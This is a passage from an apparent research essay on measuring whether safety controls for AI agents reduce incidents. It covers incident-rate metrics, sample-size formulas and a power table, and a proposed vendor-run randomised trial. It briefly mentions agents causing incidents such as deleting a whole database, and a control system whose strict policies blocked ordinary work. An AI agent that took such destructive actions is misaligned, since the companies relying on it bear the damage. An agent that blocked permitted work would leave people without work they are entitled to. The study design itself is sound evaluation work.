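The researchers should measure incidents relative to how much the agents do. A company with two incidents in 10,000 tasks has a rate of 0.2 per thousand tasks, while one with ten incidents in 500,000 tasks has a rate of 0.02, even though the second appears in the news more often. For an agent that monitors systems around the clock, incidents per hour of operation is a better measure than incidents per task. The researchers should also count how many tasks the agents complete, given how much ordinary work CaMeL's strict policies blocked.

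How many companies would this take? The simplest version compares the share of companies in each group that have at least one incident in a year. Let $p_1$ be that share without the controls, $p_2$ the share with them, and $\bar p$ the average of the two. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of seeing one where there is none. The number needed in each group is then

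$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The table shows what this gives for several cases.

| Share with an incident, without the controls | With the controls | Companies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 32.5% | about 36 |
| 10% | 5% | about 435 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 10% | 8.7% | about 7,900 |

The first row uses the Cloud Security Alliance's figure of 65%, which is based on a definition of an incident so loose that most companies have had one. At that rate, a few dozen companies would be enough to detect a halving. The existing surveys are easily large enough, and the problem is their design. But a framework that halves these common incidents may do little to prevent the rare loss of a whole database, which companies would most like to avoid.

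The number of companies differs more than tenfold between the second and third rows, but the expected number of incidents across both groups is about 65 to 70 in each row. A study needs roughly that many incidents to detect a halving, however long they take to collect. If unprotected agents have one serious incident per 100,000 tasks, each group would have to carry out about five million tasks.

The last row is for a 13% reduction, the size Marsh reported for rehearsing a response to a breach. A reduction of that size could easily be worthwhile, but a study of 435 companies per group would probably not detect it.

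The real numbers would be higher for two reasons. Companies in the waiting group might install similar controls themselves, since most of these controls are ordinary good practice. If 30% of them did, and got the full benefit, that group's rate would fall from 10% to 8.5%, and the study would need about 805 companies per group instead of 435. Results from the same company also resemble each other. If researchers count individual agents or departments instead of companies, they have to multiply the sample by

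$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of agents in each company and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 20 agents per company and a correlation of 0.05, the study needs almost twice as many agents.

NVIDIA says about 100 organisations are working with its agent-safety technologies, which would be far too few for a randomised trial even if all of them took part. A cloud vendor with tens of thousands of customers could run one much more easily by randomly giving some new customers a stricter default, such as a cumulative spending limit, while leaving everyone free to change it. Because the vendor would be testing its own product, someone else should keep the list of who got which setting and count the incidents.
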